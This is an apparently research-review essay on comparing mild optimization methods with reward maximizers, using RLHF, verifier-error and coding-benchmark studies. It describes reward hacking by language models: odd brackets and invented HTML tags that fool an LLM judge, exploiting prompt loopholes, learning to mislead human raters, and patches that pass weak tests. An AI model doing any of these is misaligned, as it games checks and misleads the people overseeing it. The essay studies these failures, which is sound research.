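It's surprising that such a weak penalty reduces accuracy at all. Suppose a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and the reference policy solves a question one time in sixteen. A policy that gives only those right answers, in their original proportions, has a KL divergence from the reference of ln 16, or 2.8 nats. With β = 0.001, it incurs a penalty of 0.003 and gains 0.94 in reward. Even on a question that the reference policy solves one time in a million, the penalty would be only 0.014. An ideally trained policy would therefore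 keep nearly all of its accuracy. But real training also adds KL through changes that don't affect whether the answers are right. So the loss in the Skywork experiment probably reflects how training responds to this kind of penalty more than it reflects a limit on what policies near the reference can achieve.

Removing the penalty can also do harm that the checker doesn't measure. *Boosting Deepresearch and LongContext Ability with Self-Generated Deepresearch Rollouts Traces* (2026) describes a model that trains on questions about long documents as an intermediate step towards web research. Without the penalty, the model could make larger gains in long-context ability, but it got worse at the searching and browsing that the research needed. The penalty therefore hurt performance if V means answering questions about documents, but helped if V means doing research.

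### One penalty on an accurate proxy and an inaccurate one

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, tested a KL penalty on the same mathematics questions with two different proxies. They say that a KL penalty limits how much a policy can learn, and propose replacing it with *gradient regularization*. This method penalizes the policy in proportion to the squared length of the gradient, which is large where a small change to the policy would change its score a lot. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks, as when some odd formatting makes a judge accept a wrong answer. The penalty steers training towards flatter regions, where the proxy should be more accurate, without limiting how far the policy can move.

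The experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. One proxy reward came from a rule that compared the model's answer with the correct one. The other came from a small language model that saw the correct answer and rated the response from 1 to 5. True utility is accuracy on test questions. Each gap below is the unpenalized model's accuracy minus the restrained model's, in percentage points.

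| Proxy and model size | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization | True-utility gap for KL | True-utility gap for gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5B | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% | +7.9 | −4.1 |
| Rule, 1.5B | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% | +0.5 | −2.8 |
| Language-model judge, 0.5B | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% | −3.5 | −20.3 |
| Language-model judge, 1.5B | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% | −53.6 | −65.9 |

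With the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 7.9 points. Because the rule checks correctness directly, this is a gap on both measures for that part of the reward. With the judge, the unpenalized models learned to fool the judge with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. Ackermann and colleagues plot the proxy scores but don't list them. In the plots, the judge's score rises steeply, while accuracy peaks early and then falls. Both kinds of restraint kept the proxy reward at more reasonable levels. For the larger model, the KL penalty therefore had a positive proxy-reward gap and a true-utility gap of −53.6 points.

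The 7.9 points probably overstate how much a KL penalty has to lower performance. Ackermann and colleagues didn't tune its strength for this task but reused β = 0.05 from their RLHF experiments, fifty times the value in the Skywork ablation. They also tried two learning rates for each of the other methods but mention only one for the KL penalty. For the 1.5B model with the rule, the 0.5-point difference could easily be due to chance.

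Even the rule-based reward didn't measure only correctness. It gave up to 2 points for the right answer and up to 3 for formatting, so a neatly formatted wrong answer could earn three fifths of the maximum. Gradient regularization scored slightly lower on formatting and higher on accuracy. A developer who looked only at the formatting score would have concluded that regularization made performance worse.

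On MATH, a harder set of problems, Ackermann and colleagues followed a 1.5B model trained on a rule-based reward without restraint. They sorted the test questions into five groups by how well the model had done on similar questions before training. Four groups had lower accuracy after 1,000 steps than after 250, and only the easiest improved, from 87.0% to 87.9%. They see this as a form of reward hacking in which the model concentrates on easy questions. This is doubtful, because a model exploiting the reward should have gained more on the easy questions than it lost on the others. Overfitting or unstable training seems at least as likely. Whatever the cause, stopping early would have improved true utility in most groups, even though the checker was accurate.

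Ackermann and colleagues used learned reward models to train models of three sizes to follow instructions. With β tuned for each size, the KL penalty raised win rates from 12.8% to 16.9%, 21.7% to 27.6%, and 44.2% to 52.8%. GPT-4.1 Nano judged these comparisons and had also supplied the preferences used to train the reward models.

A developer can also keep the penalty and move the reference. As Ackermann and colleagues describe it, ProRL (2025) replaces the reference with the current policy whenever the reward stops rising, to keep the penalty from outweighing the reward. Ackermann and colleagues tried regular resets on a summarization task with a gold reward model. One small model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β matched the resets, but the strongest model they tried gained nothing. *ARMOR* (2026) reports experiments that used the best policy found so far as the reference.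 The penalty kept training stable, but only by holding the policy too close to the reference to improve.

### What a limit on distance guarantees

Checkers sometimes accept wrong answers and reject correct ones. Code can pass the available tests but fail on inputs they don't cover, and coding benchmarks have the same weakness. An answer-matching program can reject a correct answer because the model wrote it in an unexpected form.

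Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analyse a checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. Let p be the share of answers that it accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Then U = p, V = p(1 − q), and inflation is pq. Writing a dot for a rate of change, V falls during training when

$$p\,\dot q>(1-q)\,\dot p$$

The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards errors, and the right side is the correctness gained as the checker accepts more answers. Both p and q can rise without V falling if p rises fast enough.

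In simulations of simple one-step choices, the outcome depended on how common accepted errors were at the start (q). With q = 0.1, training raised both U and V. With q = 0.3, V rose and then fell, and with q = 0.5, V fell throughout. This is partly because accepted errors influence each update in proportion to how often they occur, so they can reinforce themselves. Accepted errors also spread if they have more of whatever distinguishes right answers from rejected ones than the right answers do.

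Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that had those two right and the earlier ones wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the model's answers passed and 2.2% were correct. When the researchers used the true labels of a quarter of the accepted answers to correct the updates, 95.2% of answers were correct. Because the checker accepts every correct answer, the corrected model's proxy reward was at most 4.2 points lower, while its true utility was 93 points higher. The correction relies on information that the checker lacks, so it isn't a mild design. The researchers built the exploit into the prompts and the model's initial training, so the result doesn't show how common such failures are.

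A KL penalty has no such information. If training follows the exact gradient and starts at the reference policy, U − βK never falls, where K is the divergence from that policy. Since U can't exceed 1, this limits the distance, and a standard result called Pinsker's inequality turns that into a limit on accepted errors. With p₀ for the starting acceptance rate and A for the probability of an accepted error,

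$$K\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta},\qquad |A(\pi)-A(\pi_0)|\le\sqrt{K/2}$$

At the penalty strengths developers use, these guarantees rule nothing out. Suppose the checker accepts 30% of answers at the start. With β = 0.001, K could be as large as 700 nats, which limits the change in error probability to 18.7, but no probability can change by more than 1 anyway. Guaranteeing that accepted errors rise by at most five percentage points would take β = 140. Pinsker's inequality applies equally to correct answers, so the same β would also limit the rise in their share to five points. The penalty limits how far the policy moves but does not determine whether it moves towards correct answers or errors.

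In the ideal case, the penalty does somewhat better than that. On any given question, the KL-regularized policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by the same factor, so q stays the same. If the reference policy gives correct answers 40% of the time and accepted errors 10% of the time, these can rise to at most 80% and 20%. The true-utility gap between any two such policies is therefore 80% of the proxy-reward gap. A maximizer with no penalty need not keep this ratio, because every mixture of accepted answers earns the same reward. But as the Skywork run suggests, real training with a penalty can end up far from the ideal policy.

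Moya and colleagues also prove that no restraint based only on the checker and the training record can guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. The proof resembles the mirror-image argument by Everitt and colleagues. If the correct answers and the accepted errors swap labels, training proceeds identically, but any update that reduced errors now reduces correct answers. A KL penalty may still work on a particular task, as it did with the language-model judge. Knowing more about the task, or auditing some of the answers, can rule out one of the two labellings.

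### When the proxy-reward gap is a usable estimate

For a pass-or-fail checker, the identity relating the two gaps comes down to quantities that someone can count. As before, A(π) is how often a policy gives a wrong answer that the checker accepts. Let R(π) be how often it gives a right answer that the checker rejects. Then

$$G_V=G_U-\bigl[A(\max)-A(\text{mild})\bigr]+\bigl[R(\max)-R(\text{mild})\bigr]$$

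Suppose the maximizer's answers pass the checker eight percentage points more often than the mild design's. If 2% of each design's answers are wrong but accepted, and both designs have equal rates of wrongful rejection, the true-utility gap is also eight points. If the maximizer's rate of accepted errors rises to 12%, the gap becomes −2 points. If instead the checker wrongly rejects 5% of the mild design's answers because it can't read their formatting, and none of the maximizer's, the gap is only three points.

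The proxy-reward gap is therefore a usable estimate when the following hold:

1. The checker tests nearly everything people want from the task. A known integer answer to a competition problem does this much better than a handful of tests for a large program.
2. Both systems have similar error rates on their own outputs. An audit of the reference policy can't establish this, because training may have made a rare exploit common.
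3. The scores come from questions that neither system trained on, and they leave out rewards for formatting or other aids to training.
4. The gap is large compared with the uncertainty in the error rates.

A modest audit is often enough for the last of these. If someone checks 400 random answers from each system and finds accepted errors in about 2% of each sample, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about one point. That is precise enough to confirm most of an eight-point gap, but not to tell whether a half-point gap favours the maximizer.

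## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Whether a mild design loses true utility depends on what an evaluator compares it with. Both gaps compare it with a maximizer, but that could be a system that optimizes the proxy without limit or one that stops at a sensible point, and some papers compare with neither. There are five main candidates:

| Baseline | Question it answers | Can anyone observe its true utility? |
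|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained maximizer | Does holding back prevent harm? | Yes, by building it and judging its outputs |
| Maximizer stopped at its true-utility peak | Does the mild design hold back by the right amount? | Only by measuring true utility during optimization |
| Reference policy | Is it worth optimizing the proxy at all? | Yes, before any optimization |
| Best possible true utility | How much room for improvement is left? | Only in some simulations |
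| A rival's deployed system, with its own repairs | Could customers get something better elsewhere? | Yes, though its proxy and training are usually secret |

### One mild design against several baselines

The best-of-n curve from the gold-reward experiments shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose, with illustrative coefficients, that V = d − 0.25d² and U = 1.2d, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and the reference policy scores zero on both.

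| Policy | KL divergence (nats) | U | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-6 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Best-of-150 | 4 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-60,000 | 10 | 3.8 | 0.66 |

Suppose the mild design is best-of-6. It has 0.09 more true utility than the unrestrained maximizer, best-of-60,000, despite having 2.6 less proxy reward. It also has 0.75 more true utility than the reference policy, but 0.25 less than best-of-150, where true utility peaks. So whether the mild design gains or loses true utility, and by how much, depends on the baseline.

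The best possible true utility is far above all of these. If V is normally distributed with variance 1 among the reference policy's outputs, picking the best of 60,000 outputs by V itself would give about 4.3. The mild design falls 3.5 short, and best-of-150 falls 3.3 short. Most of the shortfall comes from the poor proxy, so we can't learn much from this baseline about whether a design optimizes too mildly.

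The mild design's lead of 0.09 also depends on how many draws the maximizer takes. The curve is symmetrical around its peak at d = 2, so V is 0.75 again at d = 3, which corresponds to about 22,000 draws. If the evaluator had used best-of-10,000 as the maximizer, the mild design would have lost by 0.06. With 24 million draws, it would have won by 0.75. Calling the maximizer "unrestrained" therefore doesn't specify a baseline unless the evaluator also gives the number of draws.

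Best-of-150 is itself a mild design, since it deliberately gives up some proxy reward. The loss of 0.25 is therefore a reason to optimize harder, but not to abandon mild optimization.

### How the checkpoint changes the answer

In reinforcement learning, how far the maximizer goes depends on which checkpoint, or saved version of the model, the evaluator scores. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on about 24,000 mathematics problems. A loophole in the prompts let the model earn reward without solving the problems. They measured true reward on problems without the loophole. Under plain reinforcement learning, the proxy reward climbed to nearly 0.9 within about 50 steps.

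Their remedy starts with brief supervised training on clean examples. They find the main directions in which this training moves the model's weights, then confine reinforcement learning to those directions. The "rank" is the number of directions they keep. They also tested gradient regularization, which Ackermann and colleagues proposed.

| Method | True reward at its peak | After one pass through the data | After two passes |
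|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.00 |
| Gradient regularization | 0.509 | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Trusted directions, rank 10 | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |
| *True-utility gap for gradient regularization* | −0.004 | −0.20 | 0 |
| *True-utility gap for trusted directions* | −0.036 | −0.342 | −0.510 |

Gradient regularization looks useless at the peak, very helpful after one pass, and useless again after two. The advantage of trusted directions is 14 times as large at the last checkpoint as at the peak. A developer who could measure true reward would have released the plain model at its peak of 0.505, so comparing at the peak is fairer if the rival developer is competent.

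That leaves an advantage of 0.036, which is less certain than the large differences later on. With 1,498 test problems, each score has a sampling error of about 0.013. The method also used clean examples that plain reinforcement learning didn't have. Even the plain runs were restrained by a KL penalty with weight 0.001, as was every other run.

Later checkpoints than those in the table might change the ranking again. Deng and colleagues say that the rank-1 version hadn't started exploiting the loophole heavily by step 400, whereas the rank-5 and rank-10 versions started at about step 200. They present the work as a preliminary study.

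### Falling below the reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* defines an optimized policy as reward hacking if its proxy correlates with true reward but the policy earns less true reward than the reference policy. The correlation requirement excludes objectives that were never sensible proxies, such as the negative of the true reward. The definition includes a threshold because an optimized policy can be mediocre without having exploited anything. The paper sets this threshold at the reference policy's true reward because, if optimization makes the system worse than that, the designer may be better off using the reference policy as it is.

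This baseline is convenient because a developer can measure it before optimizing anything. Sometimes a developer can also use a bound to show that a design beats the baseline without judging the design's outputs, as with the χ² bound for the quantilizer in the hundred-action example. But the developer has to know the correlation, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that developers can only optimize such a bound, since they don't observe the true improvement.

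The definition doesn't account for the true utility a design fails to collect. Best-of-60,000 doesn't count as reward hacking because its true utility, 0.66, is above zero, even though that is a third less than best-of-150 achieves. On that curve, reward hacking begins only beyond 16 nats, or about 24 million draws.

*Correlated Proxies* shows the same problem in simulated tasks. The mild design in the table uses the χ² penalty on occupancy measures. The last column shows the mild design's improvement over the reference policy as a share of the improvement from training on true reward. Values for the first and third tasks are in thousands.

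| Task | Unrestrained | Reference policy | Mild design | Trained on true reward | Share of improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −57.38 | −2.28 | −1.15 | −0.93 | 84% |
| Pandemic policy | −29.57 | −12.26 | −11.17 | −2.65 | 11% |
| Blood glucose | −599.0 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 | 86% |
| Watering tomatoes | 2.35 | 5.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 | over 100% |

The mild design avoids reward hacking in all four tasks and beats the unrestrained policy by a wide margin. But in the pandemic task, it achieves only about a ninth of the improvement from training on true reward. Comparing it with the reference policy or the unrestrained maximizer would not have shown this shortfall.

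In the tomato experiment, the mild design did better than training on true reward, so such training doesn't always find the best possible policy. The researchers omitted this baseline for RLHF because they found that a policy could hack even the reward model used in place of true utility.

A design's gain over the reference policy also depends on how good the reference is. A weak reference is easy to beat, but Carey's quantilizers clearly beat imitation of human play in only one of three games.

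### What it takes to stop at the peak

On the illustrative curve, the proxy U rises at the same rate before and after the peak, so a developer can find the peak only by measuring V. Suppose that answers vary in true utility with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer judges N answers from each of two settings. The difference between the two averages then has a standard error of √(2/N). Best-of-150 and best-of-60,000 differ by 0.34, so distinguishing them at two standard errors takes about 70 judged answers from each. Settings half a unit of d away from the peak are only 0.06 worse, and detecting that difference takes about 2,000 answers from each. Avoiding a large overshoot therefore takes far fewer judged answers than finding the exact peak, which would add little true utility.

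A developer has to repeat the measurement throughout training, and according to *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), human evaluation is too slow for that.

Some proxies do show when to stop training. *Critical-State RL* (2026) has a toy model with proxy U = 1 − e^(−θ) and true utility V = U − 0.15θ, where θ grows during training. V peaks at 0.565. Stopping when noisy measurements of V no longer improve gives a V of 0.560 on average, stopping when U no longer improves gives 0.547, and training to the end gives 0.449. Stopping based on U provides nearly all of the benefit of early stopping without measuring V, but only because this proxy levels off before V has fallen far.

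*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared stopping rules in a simulated cloud service where 60% of RLHF runs overoptimized and the rest kept improving. Stopping runs when their training loss levelled off caught 38% of the overoptimizing runs but also ended 25% of the healthy ones. Stopping after two consecutive falls in a separate evaluation score caught 99% of the overoptimizing runs and ended 1.5% of the healthy ones. The loss rule's poor result is unsurprising, because the researchers wrote the training curves themselves and made the loss level off at about the same point in both kinds of run. The more useful finding is that the evaluation rule depends on frequent evaluation. It saved 24% of the planned computation when runs were evaluated after every 5% of their length, but less than 1% when they were evaluated after every 30%.

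Karwowski and colleagues show how to stop safely without measuring V, given an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as vectors. If a training step makes an angle φ with the proxy, its angle with the true reward could be as large as φ + θ, and V could fall once that sum exceeds 90 degrees. The developer should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below sin θ times its maximum. If θ is 30 degrees, that threshold is half the maximum.

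In the experiments, this rule always prevented V from falling, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops as soon as any possible true reward would fall, even though most of the others would still be rising. V fell under full optimization in only 19.3% of the experiments, so in about four fifths of them full optimization already reached the highest V and stopping earlier couldn't help.

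A rival that stops well has either measured V or had a proxy that happened to signal the peak. An evaluator who picks the highest point on a measured curve gives the rival this information without counting the measurements needed to get it, and may be describing a system that nobody can build. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) illustrates the difference for stopping a language model's reasoning early. An oracle that had access to the correct answers and stopped each chain of reasoning at its best point raised accuracy by 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical stopping rules, 44 for the smaller model and 21 for the larger, improved accuracy while using fewer tokens.

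### What to hold equal

If two systems differ in resources as well as mildness, the gap between them reflects both differences, so at least three resources need to match.

Best-of-150 generates 25 times as many outputs per answer as best-of-6, and best-of-60,000 generates 10,000 times as many. A customer who pays for every output might reasonably choose best-of-6 and accept true utility that is 0.25 lower. In reinforcement learning, the extra optimization happens during training, so it need not make each answer more expensive.

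**Data** includes the judgements a developer uses to find the peak as well as the training examples. If one design has clean examples, the other should have them too. Deng and colleagues could have trained plain reinforcement learning on the same examples, or used them to choose its checkpoint. Judgements of true utility could also help train a better proxy, so a mild design that doesn't need them to decide when to stop should be allowed to use them that way.

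*Correlated Proxies* tested several penalty strengths, and the table above shows its mild results for the one with the highest true reward. The unrestrained policy had no such setting to tune, but its best checkpoint might have scored much higher than its final one, so the comparison favours mild optimization. A fixed budget can also favour early stopping, since one training run yields many checkpoints while each new penalty strength needs a separate run. Training *DeepSeek-R1* took 512 GPUs for roughly 80 hours, or about 41,000 GPU-hours, so trying five penalty strengths at full scale would take about 200,000 GPU-hours. Developers can reduce this compute by tuning on smaller models first.

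Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare different methods. KL grows with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. Going from 4 to 10 nats therefore takes about 400 times as many samples in best-of-n but only about 1.6 times as many training steps. At equal KL, best-of-n could be well past its peak true utility while reinforcement learning is still improving.

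Matching the two designs on proxy reward makes the proxy-reward gap zero by construction, so the true-utility gap is just the difference in inflation with its sign reversed. This shows which design exploits the proxy more, but not how much true utility a mild design gives up by stopping at a lower proxy score. A better comparison gives both designs the same budget for compute, data and tuning, lets each use its own stopping point, and measures the true utility each reaches.

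### Which baseline bears on competition

In the argument from competition, mild designs lose customers to higher-scoring systems, but customers can only switch to a system that somebody sells. This rules out the best possible true utility as a baseline, because no developer knows how to reach it. The reference policy matters only if a competitor sells it or something like it, in which case a mild design has to beat it.

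Testing the premise that mild designs score lower also requires comparing them with maximizers that rivals would actually sell. A rival that can see its model getting worse won't want to release the worst checkpoint, unless its customers reward high proxy scores. Developers do notice such problems. *DeepSeek-R1* reports reward hacking with its own helpfulness reward model and warns that this can reduce performance on complex reasoning. So beating a model whose true reward has fallen to 0.00 is poor evidence that a mild design could compete.

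A maximizer stopped when its true utility peaks is a more realistic baseline, but it can be too strong or too weak. It is too strong if true utility can't be measured well enough in practice to find the peak. It is too weak if repairing the proxy, for example by collecting fresh labels during training, would raise the peak. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, 2024) reports that optimizing conservatively against several reward models outperformed using a single one, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented overoptimization "at no performance cost". *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, 2023) describes a method that keeps each reward model within the range where it is a useful proxy, and searches for the limits of that range during a single run. Both methods include some restraint, so a baseline that uses them is already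 partly a mild optimizer.

For predicting whether customers will leave, the right baseline is therefore the rival's deployed system, including any repairs. Only the true-utility gap is meaningful in this comparison. The rival probably trained its system on a different proxy, so the system might score badly on the mild developer's proxy simply because it was never optimized for that proxy.

This comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to mildness, since the rival may also have a better base model or more data. To separate these, the developer needs one more system: the best one it could have built itself, with the same resources, if it hadn't insisted on the mild design. Then

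$$V_{\text{rival}}-V_{\text{mild}}=(V_{\text{rival}}-V_{\text{own}})+(V_{\text{own}}-V_{\text{mild}})$$

The last bracket is the true utility lost through mildness. Suppose the rival's system is worth 1.15 on the scale of the illustrative curve and the mild design is best-of-6, so the rival leads by 0.40. If the developer could have found the peak, it would otherwise have used best-of-150, and mildness accounts for 0.25 of the 0.40 lead. If it would have overshot to best-of-60,000, mildness reduced the lead by 0.09, and without it the developer would have lost more customers.

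## Measuring true utility with imperfect judges

Outside a simulation, an evaluator can only estimate true utility, using a *judge* such as a human rater, a test suite or another model. All judges make errors. An error that raises both systems' scores equally cancels when the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. Errors that the judge shares with the proxy are the damaging ones, because training pushes the maximizer towards outputs that trigger them.

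### How shared errors distort the gap

Suppose the judge's score J contains a fraction s of the proxy's error:

$$J=V+s\,(U-V)$$

Averaging over each system's outputs and subtracting gives the gap that the evaluator measures:

$$G_J=G_V+s\,(G_U-G_V)$$

With s = 0, this is the true-utility gap. With s = 1, the evaluator has simply measured the proxy-reward gap a second time.

In the hundred-action example with the exploit, the proxy-reward gap is 0.486 and the true-utility gap is −0.864, so the measured gap is −0.864 + 1.35s, which reaches zero at s = 0.64. A judge with s = 0.5 favours the quantilizer by only 0.19. A judge with s = 0.8 makes the quantilizer appear 0.22 worse, although its true utility is 0.864 higher.

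If the mild design is truly better, the measured gap changes sign at s = −G_V/(G_U − G_V), which is close to 1 when the proxy-reward gap is small. In the three-answer problem where C is a hack, a judge would have to share 96% of the proxy's error before the quantilizer looked worse than the maximizer. Shared errors can also make a real loss look smaller. When C is excellent, the quantilizer loses 0.08, but a judge with s = 0.5 would put the loss at 0.048.

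A judge's overall accuracy is a poor predictor of s. Suppose a judge rates the 99 honest actions correctly but gives the exploit the same score as the proxy does, 1.5. The judge is right about 99% of the actions the reference policy takes, but s = 1 for this comparison.

### Reward models and language models as judges

| Judge | Errors it probably shares with the proxy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
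| Gold reward model | Any mistakes in the labels it passes on to the proxy | Very little per output |
| Language-model win rates | Liking for long or confident answers, and more if a similar model labelled the training data | Cents or less per judgement |
| Human raters | Mistakes that look right on a quick reading | Dollars per judgement |
| Test suite | Missing tests, if training used similar ones | Cheap to run, expensive to write and check |
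| Expert audit | Fewer, but experts also overlook things | Hours of skilled work |
| Outcomes after deployment | Few for results such as a crash, many for user ratings | Delay, and whatever harm the failures do |

In the gold-model experiments, s is zero by definition because the gold model's score counts as true utility. But a proxy trained on the gold model's labels also learns the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that it leaves out overoptimization caused by labels that miss what people intended. For example, labellers may choose options that only appear to match their intent.

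The same thing happens when a language model supplies the training preferences and then judges the results, as GPT-4.1 Nano did in the instruction-following experiments by Ackermann and colleagues. Its scores can show where the reward model failed to learn the judge's preferences, but not where those preferences were wrong. Wang and colleagues similarly note that a policy trained on AI feedback can learn to exploit the feedback model's blind spots.

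Using a different language model as the judge helps only to a limited extent, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

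Kim and colleagues also used some of the models to mark the others' answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own provider, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. If a maximizer and a mild design come from different providers, the choice of judge could therefore favour one for reasons unrelated to mildness.

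### Human raters and answers that look right

People can also share a proxy's errors, particularly if the proxy learned from similar people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks where the researchers knew the right answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program.

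For the question-answering task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on human evaluations of similar arguments and one on general preferences from a chatbot comparison site. For programming, the model was rewarded for passing the two simplest available tests, after a pilot study showed that people checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The researchers recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience to rate answers to 250 questions per task from the models before and after reinforcement learning. Raters had three minutes per answer and ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgements.

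| Task and training reward | Change in human approval | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | Wrong answers approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed with training. If we treat the trained model as the maximizer and the initial model as the comparison design, human raters would report a gap of 6 to 14 points in the maximizer's favour when the true gap is close to zero. Raters used the full three minutes on the questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so reduced effort doesn't explain the reported gap.

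In the programming task, human ratings correlated more strongly with the proxy (0.59) than with correctness (0.49), as one would expect if the raters shared the proxy's errors. This is partly a consequence of the study's design, because Wen and colleagues built the proxy to imitate human checking.

Some of the paper's other results may come from faults in the training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the question-answering reward models never saw the passage. The policy saw only a shortened version. In roughly 86–88% of cases, according to a check by GPT-4o, that version lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model could therefore still reward the policy for sounding right, even though the policy had little chance of learning to answer correctly. About a third of the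 programming prompts were also cut short.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages and a newer base model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had stayed at about 50%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the proxy reward rose. They didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the models for the other two rows of the table.

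*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a LessWrong version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. The team argues that many companies also have to truncate inputs, and says it withheld the passage from the task-specific reward model to represent people who have no time to read it. That seems a fair description of some human supervision, but a developer who wanted a useful model would surely show the model the text it has to answer questions about.

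The human ratings are still informative about judges, because the raters had the passage and still approved about two thirds of the trained model's wrong answers. But the experiment no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF usually produces such a model, or that effects of this size are typical.

### Test suites that are too strict or too weak

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard benchmark for AI coding, has 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of an issue and writes a patch, which counts as correct if it passes hidden tests. Three experts screened each problem in advance, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 problems that its o3 model didn't solve consistently. Most of the flawed problems had tests that were too strict. In one case, the tests required a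 function name that the issue never mentioned, so many valid patches failed.

OpenAI audited only problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If no other problem had a flaw, the overall share of flawed problems would be about 16%. An audit of failures is also good at finding tests that reject correct solutions but bad at finding tests that accept wrong ones.

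All the frontier models that OpenAI checked could also reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, so those tasks were probably in their training data. A model that has memorized the original fix can supply the function name that a strict test requires. If the mild design and the maximizer share a base model, this advantage may largely cancel out when they are compared, but a rival's system could have memorized more.

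OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later retracted the advice. It estimates in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. AI agents with a human supervisor counted 200 broken tasks, and software engineers counted 249. The two groups disagreed most about tests that were too weak. The engineers named these as the most common issue for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so for 4.1%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit of the full set, which found 15–24% of tasks unsolvable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

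Tests that are too weak matter most when comparing a mild design with a maximizer, because a system trained on tests can exploit the missing checks to gain reward without doing the work. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports that 18.6% of the patches from 39 coding agents that pass SWE-bench Verified fail a strengthened set of tests.

They also tested whether a language-model reviewer could catch such patches. Three Claude 5.5 models each reviewed 90 patches that had passed the original tests, 55 of which were wrong. The reviewers could read the code and run their own tests.

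| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted at low effort | Wrong patches accepted at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus | 67% | 45% |
| Sonnet | 65% | 49% |
| Haiku | 78% | 51% |

If U = 1 for passing the original tests and V = 0 for a wrong patch, a reviewer's s for this type of error is the share of wrong patches it accepts. The values of s range from 0.45 to 0.78, on both sides of the 0.64 threshold from the hundred-action example. These wrong patches came from ordinary coding agents, and a policy trained against the tests might find errors that are harder to spot. The reviews cost an average of about nine cents each for Opus and half a cent for Haiku.

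The strengthened tests are also disputable. Shen and colleagues rechecked all 90 labels and changed 11. They also report that in 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the failed test may require something the issue didn't specify. If those 32 patches are excluded, the evidence that more effort reduces errors is no longer convincing.

### Experts and outcomes

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the tests with a more demanding judge. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, asked four maintainers of three open-source projects to review 296 patches by AI models and 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch, and they accepted only 68% of the human ones.

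To allow for this noise, METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%. The adjusted rates were still about 24 percentage points below the models' test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue or broke other code, while others were just badly written. GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models, so models with similar test scores can differ in ways that maintainers care about.

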